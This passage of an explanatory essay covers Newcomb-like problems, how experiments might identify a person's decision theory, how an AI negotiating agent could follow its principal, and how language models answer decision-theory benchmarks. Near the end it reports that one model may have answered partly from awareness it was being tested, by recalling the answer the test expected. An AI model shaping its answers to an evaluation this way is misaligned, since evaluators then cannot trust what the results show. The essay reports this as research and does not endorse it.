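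The show is an imperfect test of what people do for large sums, because contestants choose in front of friends, employers and a national audience. Someone who steals after a plain promise may face consequences later, which gives even a selfish CDT agent some reason to split. The anonymous laboratory games remove that reason but involve only a few dollars. No experiment seems to combine anonymity with stakes like those in the desert.

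### Why keeping a promise does not identify a theory

People who keep promises against their own interest, when nobody can punish them, have roughly the disposition the driver is looking for. She doesn't need to know whether it comes from conscience or from FDT. Frank has argued that emotions such as guilt may have survived in humans partly because other people can detect them and prefer partners who have them. If so, honest people get some of the benefits claimed for FDT without thinking about predictors.

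To find out which, an experimenter would have to separate the promise from the prediction. The table shows what different travellers would do once safe, if nobody else would ever find out.

| How he came to be rescued | Traveller who minds breaking his word | Selfish FDT traveller | Selfish CDT or EDT traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promised, and the driver read his intentions | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
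| He promised, and the driver decided by tossing a coin | Pays | Keeps the money | Keeps the money |
| He promised nothing, but she predicted that he would pay if asked | May keep the money | Pays | Keeps the money |

Vanberg's experiment resembles the second row because no prediction affected what the dictators received. Of the dictators who had promised, 73% still paid. The third row would be the real test of FDT, but gratitude could also lead a traveller to pay. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem avoids this problem because the predictor has done nobody a favour, and researchers could run it for small sums with a working predictor.

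An AI agent would have the same difficulty learning from its principal's promises. Suppose a printer offers to rush the packaging firm's order overnight if the buying agent promises a $500 bonus. No contract covers the bonus, and the firm will never use this printer again. The boxes arrive on time. If the agent knows the firm's owner always keeps her word, it knows it should pay, whatever theory she follows. But it can't tell from her record whether to forgo the $100 handling credit from the earlier seller. Nobody made a promise in that case, and an owner who keeps all her promises could still want her agent to claim the credit.

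## Whether a choice identifies the decision theory behind it

A choice alone doesn't show which decision theory a person follows, because the choice also depends on what she believes and wants. She may take one box because she follows EDT or FDT, because she follows CDT and holds an unusual belief, or because she misread the question. Similarly, she may keep a promise because she follows FDT or out of conscience.

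Sjölander's equations give each person one variable for the decision theory she follows and another for her own model of the world, and her act depends on both. In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent refrains from smoking if she wrongly believes that smoking causes cancer, and an EDT agent smokes if she has never heard that smokers get cancer more often. Someone who knew only what they did would probably guess both theories wrong.

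### Ways to arrive at one box

As before, T is the certain sum and M is the prize. Someone who follows EDT takes one box if she thinks the predictor's accuracy is above (M + T) / (2M). Someone who follows FDT does the same calculation, but only if the forecast depends on her decision procedure.

A CDT agent can also take one box. Dilip Ninan's argument, as *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* summarises it, is that anyone who faces Newcomb's problem ought to give at least a small credence to the idea that her choice affects the box. Call this credence *q*. If the influence is real, suppose that the million is in the box exactly when she takes one box. If it isn't, the million is there with some probability *r*, whatever she does. Under CDT the options are worth

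U(one box) = qM + (1 − q)rM

U(both boxes) = qT + (1 − q)(rM + T)

The terms with *r* cancel, so the expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by qM − T. A CDT agent therefore takes one box when *q* is above T/M, which is 0.001 with Newcomb's sums. Someone who is 99.8% sure that her choice can't affect the box has a *q* of 0.002, so according to CDT she should still take one box. Neal excludes this person from his version of the problem by requiring participants to ignore the possibility that they are mistaken about the setup, but an experimenter can't ensure that real participants do so.

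Ninan also notes that people no longer feel drawn to the evidential answer in medical Newcomb problems, although the evidence and the causes are arranged in the same way. He concludes that the attraction of one box was never evidential. His explanation requires people to suspect an influence in one case and not in the other. With the sums used earlier, a CDT agent would refrain from smoking if her credence that refraining removes the lesion were about 0.001, so it must be lower than that. This difference in suspicion is plausible, since a machine that is never wrong makes people suspect a trick, while nobody thinks that today's cigarette affects a lesion that is already there. But the contrast counts only against a simple version of EDT, because an FDT agent also takes one box and smokes, as does an EDT agent who can feel her craving.

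Ninan's explanation is much weaker when the stakes are small. With $1 and $3, T/M is one third, and a person who sees a one-in-three chance of backward influence has badly misunderstood the rules. Some people do misunderstand them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the experiments with an invented AI predictor and quotes some participants' reasons. In the freelancing story, where the AI had already made its decision, one participant wrote that "the AI will screen me out if I try to apply to both". Another turned down the rival job interview to avoid "jeopardizing" the first company's offer. If they meant this literally, they had a false belief and reasoned from it as CDT recommends.

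Neal's argument that a participant can't tell whether she is the predictor's simulation gives a CDT agent another route to one box. It applies to nearly perfect predictors, which he thinks would have to work by simulation, and it assumes a functionalist view, on which anything that works like a mind has experiences like one. Let *s* be a participant's credence that she is the simulation, and assume that a simulated participant cares about the real one's winnings. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put M in the real participant's box. If she is real, it costs her T. One-boxing is better when

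sM > (1 − s)T, that is, when s > T / (M + T).

With Newcomb's amounts, this threshold is just under 0.001. If the predictor runs one simulation and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, *s* is 0.5 and one-boxing is better by an expected $499,500. Neal follows CDT in every version, taking one box against this simulating predictor and both boxes against a realistic one. An observer who knew only those two choices might conclude that he was inconsistent.

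| Reasoning | Quantity that must be high enough | Threshold with $1,000 and $1,000,000 | Threshold with $1 and $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Predictor's accuracy | 0.5005 | 0.667 |
| FDT | Accuracy of a predictor that models her reasoning | 0.5005 | 0.667 |
| CDT, suspecting influence | Credence that the choice affects the box | 0.001 | 0.333 |
| CDT, suspecting simulation | Credence that she is the simulation | 0.001 | 0.25 |

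Philosophers have defended one-boxing on other grounds too. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's mental states must be coherent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to include a follow-through after the ball has gone. Wolfgang Spohn argues that even causal theorists should take one box, because the participant had in effect decided before the prediction and deliberating only reveals that decision. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a different conclusion. Others think CDT is probably right but take one box as a hedge, because so much more is at stake if it is wrong.

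Some one-boxers have reasons that fit no theory. Naito and Shirado quote six people who took one box after being told that an AI had predicted their choice. Three said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would expect. One took only Box B because she thought the AI would see her as cautious and predict that she would take the guaranteed dollar. But if the AI had predicted that, Box B was empty, and she would get nothing instead of $1. Only one of the six clearly used evidential reasoning, writing that if the AI was very accurate, the way to win the most was to commit to Box B. Naito and Shirado don't give counts for each kind of reason, so we can't tell how many one-boxers were trying to outguess the AI. They found that one-boxers scored higher on a test of AI literacy, which suggests that one-boxing doesn't simply come from ignorance about AI.

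Finally, some people take one box by mistake. In the chatbot experiment, 15% of participants gave up a dollar when a random device had filled the box. If these were all mistakes, and mistakes become rarer as they cost more in the way Naito and Shirado's models assume, then a $2 mistake should happen only about 3% of the time. Raising the certain sum should therefore remove careless one-boxers much faster than it removes people who are nearly sure that the predictor is right.

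### Ways to arrive at two boxes

A two-boxer may be a CDT agent who trusts the predictor and thinks its record is irrelevant, or an EDT agent who doesn't trust it. Neal explains how someone could accept that a predictor is right about 90% of people and still not expect it to be right about her. If she has a characteristic that fewer than 10% of people share, the predictor's record could come from being right about everyone else. His example is a philosophy student who used to be a military intelligence officer. A predictor that is good at predicting philosophy students might have no skill at predicting her. This would be harder to believe if the predictor were 99.99% accurate, because she would have to be one in ten thousand.

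How much an EDT agent must distrust the predictor before she takes both boxes depends on the money. Suppose she thinks the predictor is 90% accurate for ordinary people and no better than a coin toss for exceptional ones, and let *e* be her credence that she is exceptional. Her estimate of its accuracy for herself is then 0.9 − 0.4*e*. With $1 and $3, EDT recommends both boxes once *e* is above 0.58. With Newcomb's sums, *e* must be above 0.998. Someone who takes both boxes in a small-stakes game could therefore easily be an EDT agent who doubts the predictor, but an EDT agent who understands the original problem would take both only if she thought the predictor was barely better than chance at predicting her.

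An EDT agent also takes both boxes if she can work out the prediction. In a story by Viger and colleagues, an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time, and a philosophy student takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The student says Cassandra asked her only whether she was a philosophy student. As Neal points out, she knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Taking it alone would win nothing. EDT, FDT and CDT all recommend both boxes here, so the student's choice doesn't show which of them she follows.

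Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Suppose an EDT agent plays for $1 and $3 against a predictor she thinks is 70% accurate. If she cares only about the average payoff, she takes one box, which is worth $2.10 against $1.90 for both. If she values money by its square root, a common way to represent caution, one box is worth 0.7 × √3 = 1.21 and both boxes are worth 0.7 × √1 + 0.3 × √4 = 1.30, so she takes both. Under CDT, caution makes no difference because both boxes always pay $1 more. Naito and Shirado found that people who were more willing to take risks were more likely to take one box (p = 0.003). This is some evidence that not everyone was reasoning causally, but it could also mean that some people saw Box B as a gamble and ignored the prediction. One two-boxer explained that both boxes guaranteed "a minimum of $1", which could be caution or a preference for the option that sounded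 safe.

### The argument from popular choice to EDT

These possibilities affect the argument from popular opinion, which Greene and colleagues call the *theory choice argument*. It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Choosing one box reveals an evidential intuition.
2. If most people have a particular intuition about decisions, that is a reason to adopt a theory that fits it.
3. Most people choose one box.
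4. So most people have an evidential intuition (from 1 and 3).
5. So there is a reason to adopt EDT (from 2 and 4).

The data count most strongly against premise 1. Most evidential theorists accept it, as do some causal theorists, including Gibbard, Harper and Joyce. But judging by the groups with a random device, up to a third of the people who took one box against an AI in the chatbot experiment might have done so without a predictor, which EDT can't explain. The people who tried to outguess the AI are also exceptions. Even a careful one-boxer who understood everything might be following FDT, in which case the argument would support FDT as much as EDT.

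Premise 2 is a claim about how to do philosophy, and no survey can refute it. Nozick later accepted something like it when he argued that one theory should combine causal and evidential intuitions because Newcomb's problem arouses both. Critics reply that people make systematic errors in many kinds of decision, so their intuitions may be a poor guide to a theory of rational choice. The reversal between Greene and colleagues' two experiments also leaves unclear which answer a theory should fit.

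Greene and colleagues' second experiment counts against premise 3, and so do the paid games with an AI predictor, in which fewer than half of the participants took one box. But one box is the more common choice in most polls, so premise 3 seems true for some presentations of the problem and false for others.

Premise 1 matters more than premise 3, the other empirical premise. Another survey could restore premise 3, but if premise 1 is false, even a unanimous vote for one box would not show that people have evidential intuitions. Greene and colleagues face a similar difficulty because they reconcile one-boxing with CDT by assuming a tacit causal belief that nobody measured. We can always make a one-boxer fit CDT by supposing she sees a slight chance that her choice influences the prediction, and a two-boxer fit EDT by supposing she distrusts the predictor.

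### Why observing more choices is not enough

Watching the same person in many situations cannot narrow the explanations of her choices to one if we assume nothing about how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a study of *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers what a person wants from what she does. They divide the person into a *reward function*, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases, mistakes and false beliefs. The program has only the behaviour to work from, and must find a planner and a reward function that would produce it together.

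For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always behave that way. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of values.

Suppose the packaging firm's owner plays for $1 and $3 against a predictor that she and everyone else believe is 80% accurate, and she takes one box. Each row of the table fully explains her choice.

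| How she chooses | What she values | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better option according to EDT | Having more money | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Takes the worse option according to EDT | Having less money | −2.40 | −1.60 |
| Takes whatever has the higher immediate value | The act of taking one box | 1 | 0 |
| Takes one box regardless | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The rows differ on what would be good for her. A gift of $100 would please her in the first row, upset her in the second, and leave her indifferent in the other two. We can't settle which row is right by observing more of her choices. If the accuracy fell to 60%, an EDT agent who wanted money would switch to both boxes, because they would be worth $2.20 against $1.80 for one. The woman in the second row would switch too, since she picks the lower value, which is now −2.20. Reversing both an agent's values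 and her way of choosing leaves her behavior the same in every possible situation. We can also describe the third and fourth women so that they switch, by saying that the third values taking one box at 80% accuracy and both boxes at 60%, and that the fourth does the same automatically.

This problem is worse than the usual ambiguity about preferences, because reversing a person's values changes which outcomes she prefers. Doubling every value, the case economists are used to, changes neither her choices nor her preferences among outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that an agent that doesn't know her values can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, she could have values under which its actions fall short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

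Simplicity may not favour the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any adequate explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Explanations like those in the third and fourth rows contain little else, so they are always close to the shortest possible. The reversed explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs. An accurate account of a real person, by contrast, would have to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, with supporting arguments, that realistic accounts are more complex. Their results about the other explanations depend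 on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

People constantly judge what others want and where they have been irrational, and they often agree. Behaviour and simplicity can't explain this agreement, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what someone is likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. With a few such assumptions, a program may be able to learn the rest from data.

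Hardly anyone would deny that the owner prefers more money to less, and in the toy example this assumption removes every row except the first. But it doesn't rule out an owner who follows FDT, or a CDT agent who thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the predictor's simulation, since they also want money and take one box. So the difficulty for experiments on Newcomb's problem is smaller than the theorem suggests, and it comes mostly from beliefs. Telling these people apart would take further assumptions, such as that they use the same rule across problems and that they report their beliefs roughly accurately.

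Those assumptions are reasonable but can be wrong. Most students in the cold-water experiment denied trying to change their tolerance, and they were probably sincere but mistaken. Asking people which rule they consider rational also has problems. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles. Some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer.

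### What would identify a rule

An experimenter who accepts these assumptions can learn a lot by asking each participant for the largest certain sum he would give up to take only the opaque box, instead of having him make a single choice. Suppose the prize is M and he thinks the predictor's accuracy is *p* for both choices. If he follows EDT, he will give up anything below (2p − 1)M. If he follows CDT and gives credence *q* to the possibility that his choice influences what is in the box, he will give up anything below qM.

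| Announced accuracy, with a $3 prize | EDT, trusts the announcement | EDT, thinks accuracy is halfway between the announced figure and 50% | CDT, 10% credence in influence | CDT, certain there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0 |
| 75% | $1.50 | $0.75 | $0.30 | $0 |
| 90% | $2.40 | $1.20 | $0.30 | $0 |
| 99% | $2.94 | $1.47 | $0.30 | $0 |
| 100% | $3.00 | $1.50 | $0.30 | $0 |

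When the predictor is 60% accurate, the doubtful EDT agent and the suspicious CDT agent name the same sum, so a test at one level of accuracy can't distinguish them. Testing at several levels can, because only the EDT agent's sum rises with accuracy. This method would also settle a disagreement about ordinary people. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate, but Neal thinks many would still take one.

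The last two rows provide another check, because moving from 99% to 100% is worth 6 cents to an EDT agent who trusts the announcement. People commonly feel that an infallible predictor makes a special difference. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that this feeling is irrational and reflects a known cognitive illusion. If participants' sums jumped at 100%, some of them would be responding to the word "certain" instead of following any of these rules.

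Varying the stakes and the predictor's accuracy can still fail to separate CDT from EDT. Suppose a CDT agent follows Greene and colleagues' rule of thumb about strong correlations, and her suspicion *q* that her choice influences the contents rises with the predictor's accuracy *p* so that *q* always equals 2*p* − 1. She will then name the same sums as an EDT agent at every level of accuracy and every prize. Only her beliefs distinguish her, so the experimenter has to ask how often the predictor would be right if the participant took one box, how often if he took both, and whether taking one box could change what is already in the boxes. Since these questions may themselves change the choice, half of the participants should answer them after choosing.

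A question about news value is much more useful once the experimenter knows these beliefs. Suppose someone takes both boxes in the original problem and says that the machine is 80% accurate. A textbook CDT agent in this position would hope to learn that she had taken one box. An EDT agent with the same belief would have taken one box. The question should ask participants to consider only the money.

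An experimenter could separate EDT from FDT by keeping the predictor's accuracy constant and changing how it works. One predictor could use the participant's age and place of birth, and another could use a transcript of how she reasoned about similar problems. EDT treats the two alike if she thinks they are equally accurate for her. FDT gives her a reason to take one box only to the extent that a prediction depends on her reasoning.

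Giving the same people different problems would also help. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* presented a forerunner of FDT that takes one box, cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and gives the causal answer in Solomon's problem, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion. He said that it does this "for reasons similar to human intuition". This is partly a claim about people, and it implies that the same person should often give all three answers. Nobody seems to have tested this. The pattern would need careful interpretation, because a generous CDT agent who suspected that their choice slightly influenced what was in the box would give the same three answers.

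One answer per problem would be too few to reliably identify a person's decision theory. Someone who follows FDT but slips 15% of the time would match the FDT column on all four problems in the first section's table only 52% of the time. If she answered three versions of each problem and the experimenter counted her majority answer, this would rise to 78%. But repetition lets participants try to influence later predictions. The experimenter could prevent this by making every prediction before the first choice, revealing no results until the end, and paying for one randomly chosen problem.

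### The closest studies so far

No study meets all these requirements. Shafir and Tversky come closest to meeting the requirement for several problems. Their 40 participants answered both Newcomb's problem and many prisoner's dilemmas, and the answers to one predicted the answers to the other moderately well. This suggests that something in a person carries over between the problems, which could be a decision rule, trust in others or a dislike of seeming greedy. Greene and colleagues asked about news value but not about the machine's accuracy.

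Naito and Shirado measured each person's belief in the AI's accuracy and fitted a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning to the choices. One-boxers and two-boxers thought the AI about equally accurate (p = 0.080 without a chat and 0.634 with one). If everyone had followed EDT and assumed the AI was equally accurate for both choices, the one-boxers should have given clearly higher estimates. So differences in belief don't explain who took one box, though each person estimated the accuracy only for the choice they had made.

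Each participant chose only once, so the mixture model couldn't estimate anyone's personal mix of rules. Its figure of 0.68 for people with an AI predictor could mean that about two-thirds of them reasoned evidentially, or that each of them leaned toward evidential reasoning. It is also unclear what the mixture measures. Naito and Shirado define it by "internal coherence", the probability that a person's actual choice will match the one she expected to make, and their model treats someone with no coherence as a causal reasoner. But an EDT agent who thought that her final choice revealed nothing about what the AI had detected would make the same calculation, so the model may be measuring that belief rather than a decision rule.

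Their five-round experiment recorded five choices and five beliefs for each of 201 people, which is enough to start looking at individuals. In the group where the AI always predicted two boxes, participants' estimates of its accuracy rose by about one percentage point per round, while their one-boxing fell. An EDT agent could have done the same, although it looks like the reverse of what EDT recommends. Participants could see that the AI was always right when they took both boxes and always wrong when they took one, and an EDT agent who noticed this would also have stopped taking one box. We can't tell whether participants noticed, because they were asked a single question about accuracy. A repeat of the experiment would need to ask about each choice separately.

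## What an AI agent could follow in its principal's choices

An AI agent negotiating for someone has to act without waiting for experiments that might identify her decision theory. It could follow what most people choose, her own past choices, a theory she has endorsed, her judgment after hearing the arguments, or an instruction she wrote for that case. Only the instruction reliably gives a definite answer in a Newcomb-like negotiation, but people may instruct a machine to do something they would not do themselves. Without an instruction, the agent's choice will depend on the language model that runs it, and recent models mostly give answers that go against CDT.

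### A negotiation with a forecast in it

Suppose the packaging firm's agent is negotiating a year's supply of boxes. Before the talks, the supplier's software forecasts whether the agent will ask for free delivery, which would save the firm $500. The supplier always agrees when a buyer asks. If the software forecasts that the agent won't ask, the supplier seals an offer with a $4,000 discount. Otherwise it seals one at the ordinary price. The agent sees the sealed price only after the two sides have agreed on delivery. The forecasts have been right 75% of the time, both for buyers who asked and for buyers who didn't. The firm will never deal with this supplier again.

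Asking leaves the firm $500 better off whichever price is in the envelope, so under CDT the agent should ask. Under EDT it shouldn't, because not asking is worth 0.75 × $4,000 = $3,000 and asking is worth $500 + 0.25 × $4,000 = $1,500. Not asking is better under EDT whenever the forecast's accuracy is above 4,500 / 8,000, or 56.25%. Under FDT, as with the handling credit, the answer depends on whether the forecast models how the agent decides.

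| What the agent follows | What it needs | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice | A poll on a similar case | Asks or doesn't, depending on the poll |
| The owner's past choices | Her choices in Newcomb-like cases, and what she believed at the time | Probably asks, but on weak evidence |
| The owner's stated theory | The theory, and the software's accuracy and method | Asks under CDT, doesn't under EDT |
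| Her verdict after hearing the arguments | Her time, and a fair account of both sides | Whatever she decides |
| Her instruction for the case | An owner who foresaw the case | Whatever the instruction requires |

### The majority's choice and the owner's record

An agent that followed most polls on Newcomb's problem would give up the free delivery. But in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, two nearly identical questionnaires produced opposite majorities, so the agent's choice would depend on which one it used. The closest match to the negotiation is probably the set of everyday stories in which Naito and Shirado had an AI forecast people's decisions. People took the extra benefit in about 73% of those choices, so an agent following them would ask for free delivery. Even if every poll agreed, an agent that followed the majority would ask every time, including for the 27%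 of owners who would rather it didn't.

The owner's own past choices seem more relevant, but nearly all of them come from cases where the theories agree. Suppose she has asked for free delivery in 200 ordinary negotiations, and the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that she follows EDT or CDT. Both theories recommend asking when there is no forecast, so the agent should still think the two equally likely.

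Suppose the agent finds one Newcomb-like choice in its owner's past, in which she took the sure benefit. If she acts on her theory 85% of the time and definitely trusted the predictor, the probability that she follows EDT falls to 15%. If the agent thinks there is only an even chance that she trusted the predictor, the probability falls only to 37%, because someone who follows EDT but distrusts the predictor would also take the sure benefit. At 37%, the agent's decision depends on how it handles its uncertainty about her theory. It asks for delivery if it acts on the likelier theory, but not if it weights the money at stake by its confidence in each theory, because asking loses $1,500 according to EDT, while not asking loses $500 according to CDT.

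The owner's past choices may also depend on the forecasts made about her. In Naito and Shirado's five-round game, the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its forecasts never changed, because people it repeatedly predicted would take both boxes gradually stopped taking only one. An agent that studied the owner after such a run could mistake her response to a particular predictor for a general rule she follows.

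### A stated theory, a considered verdict and an instruction

Most people have no stated theory, but suppose the owner accepts causal decision theory (CDT). "Follow CDT" could then mean two things. If the supplier has already sealed its price, CDT recommends asking. But the owner may have chosen her agent before the supplier made its forecast, and if the supplier's software forecasts by studying the agent, her choice of agent helps cause the price. An agent that won't ask is then worth $3,000 to her and one that will is worth $1,500, so CDT recommends choosing one that won't.

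Oesterheld (2019) notes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that this difficulty is general. CDT and EDT each recommend that an agent change itself to follow a slightly different theory, so someone convinced of either might not want an AI that uses it. Knowing which theory an owner accepts therefore may not be enough to know how her agent should behave.

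The agent could instead explain both arguments to her and do what she then decides. This doesn't require her to have a theory, and it gives her a chance to correct misunderstandings. But the arguments don't lead everyone to the same place, since even decision theorists disagree. The agent also has to choose the words. It could check her answer by describing the deal twice, with and without the cases in which the forecast is wrong, and accept her verdict only if it is the same both times. If a single group would have answered the two questionnaires as the two samples did, at least 51% of its members would fail that check. (The two samples came from different websites, so the true figure could be lower.)

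An instruction written for this kind of case avoids most of these problems. If the owner has written "don't ask for extras when the supplier has already sealed a price based on a forecast", the agent doesn't have to infer what she would choose. An instruction written for other cases helps much less. Someone who told her agent to "get every concession you can" may never have considered forecasts, in which case an agent that took her literally would negotiate in a way she didn't intend.

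### What people tell machines to do for them

Experiments with programmed vehicles give some idea of what instructions people would write. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) studied social dilemmas, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), 1,225 volunteers took part in computerised experiments involving autonomous vehicles. People cooperated more when they programmed their vehicles than when they drove themselves.

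Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected people to choose more selfishly when programming a machine, because earlier work suggested they might do so when acting through a human representative. The researchers' explanation for the more selfless choices is that short-term selfish rewards are less salient to someone programming a machine. They also found that personal experience influenced how people programmed the vehicles, so the same person might write a different instruction after bad experiences on the road.

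The packaging firm's owner might likewise ask for free delivery if she were in the talks herself, but tell her agent not to. An agent that learned from her conduct would then ask, against her instruction. It isn't obvious which choice better represents her. She is calmer when she gives the instruction, but she may care more about the $500 when she is the one who has to give it up. Her instruction should still take priority, if only because she addressed it to the agent.

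People also cooperated more through machines in a game where group members face a shared risk and decide how much to contribute to the common good. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that groups succeeded more often when participants let an artificial agent play for them. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents. Participants wrongly believed that agents would contribute less than people, which could lead someone to tell her own agent to contribute less.

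Delegating to AI can also increase dishonest behaviour, as Köbis and colleagues found in a 2025 *Nature* paper cited by Naito and Shirado. Cooperation and honesty are different, and a principal could want more of one and less of the other. None of these experiments included a predictor, so they show how delegation changes the way people treat others, but not which decision theory people would choose for their agents.

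A general instruction about an agent's character can also have effects that its principal didn't ask for. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people played social dilemmas, with communication, against language-model agents that had been given selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people do. But the fair agents, like human players, occasionally broke promises to cooperate that they had made before the game. An owner who wants her agent to keep its promises as well as be fair would need to tell it both.

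### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

If the owner leaves no instruction, the agent's move depends on the language model behind it. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of its 537 questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given scenario, have objectively correct answers. The other 130 test the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

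In 2024, models that scored better on the first kind of question tended to agree more with EDT on the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on pre-release tests, describes the same pattern in newer models. It also shows that a given model understood the theories better and agreed more with EDT when Anthropic let it use more computation on its answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Fable 5 scored 98% on the questions with correct answers, compared with the 40% expected from guessing.

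An "EDT" answer on this test is usually an FDT answer too, because the questions were meant to separate EDT from CDT. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose that answer 10 times. So it chose what it took to be the FDT answer in 100 of 102 cases, though no expert had checked whether it was right about FDT.

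One of the 12 is XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or there is a scandal and the recipient won't pay. The scandal would cost $150 million. Someone who follows EDT and gets the letter pays, because paying means there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Suppose the chance of a scandal is 1%. Someone who would pay loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is, an average of $100.5 million. Someone who would refuse loses money only when there is a scandal, an average of $1.5 million. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, and Mythos 5 refused.

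However, its reasoning in that transcript points to a weakness in the whole test, because a model that has read the literature can appear to follow FDT by recalling what FDT's inventors wrote. Mythos 5 recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favour refusing, and then named the answer it thought the question expected. Anthropic acknowledges that the choice may partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

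The results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fit FDT less neatly. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post, members of the DTBench team reviewed the questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT. There were 17, excluding those that mix decision theory with other matters. The team thought that EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so the model's disagreement with EDT on those questions was also disagreement with FDT. FDT clearly differs from ordinary EDT for substantive reasons on only two.

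In the team's example of a mixed question, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as siding with CDT on the test. But someone who rejects CDT could give the same answer because they think the user wouldn't care.

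Models give much the same answer when researchers ask them which theory is right. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100. An informal check, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that the major models take one box and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which matches FDT. ("Thirder" refers to an unrelated probability puzzle.) The post suggests that the models may have absorbed the views of people who write about decision theory online, such as LessWrong members. If so, their agreement is closer to one opinion repeated many times than to many independent opinions. Most decision theorists favour taking two boxes.

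### How training can change the answer

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* shows how easily training can change a model's view. The experiment trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the other player lost 1. In one version, two vendors chose whether to hold their prices or slash them.

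The researchers generated 16 answers at a time, scored each one against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 0.47 points. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more common. The same happens with any mix of cooperators and defectors, even though a group of only cooperators averages 1 point and a group of only defectors averages 0.

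After 70 rounds of this training, which did not teach it any arguments for CDT, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory when asked directly. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. The net shift was about a third of the answers that had favoured only EDT. The model's view also depended on the wording. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it said no all 20 times, both before and after. The training games were close copies of the textbook problem, and the researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to push so directly towards CDT.

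Training on human judgements could pass on people's inconsistency as well. In a common method, raters compare two answers, and a scoring model learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores. Suppose raters judged the negotiation as the two groups of Americans judged the game-show story. After one description, 84.8% would prefer that the agent not ask for delivery, and not asking would score 1.72 points more than asking. After the other, only 33.7% would prefer it, and not asking would score 0.68 points less. If the scoring model distinguished the two descriptions, the agent would learn to ask or not depending on the description. If it didn't, its scores would reflect the pooled raters, 59% of whom prefer not asking, and not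 asking would score 0.37 points more. An agent trained to get the highest score would then never ask, though four in ten raters thought it should.

Consistent raters wouldn't necessarily pass on their own decision theory either. Oesterheld points out that training an agent on an overseer's scores involves two decision theories, the one the overseer uses to calculate the scores and the one the agent uses to pursue high scores. Which one determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer sees.

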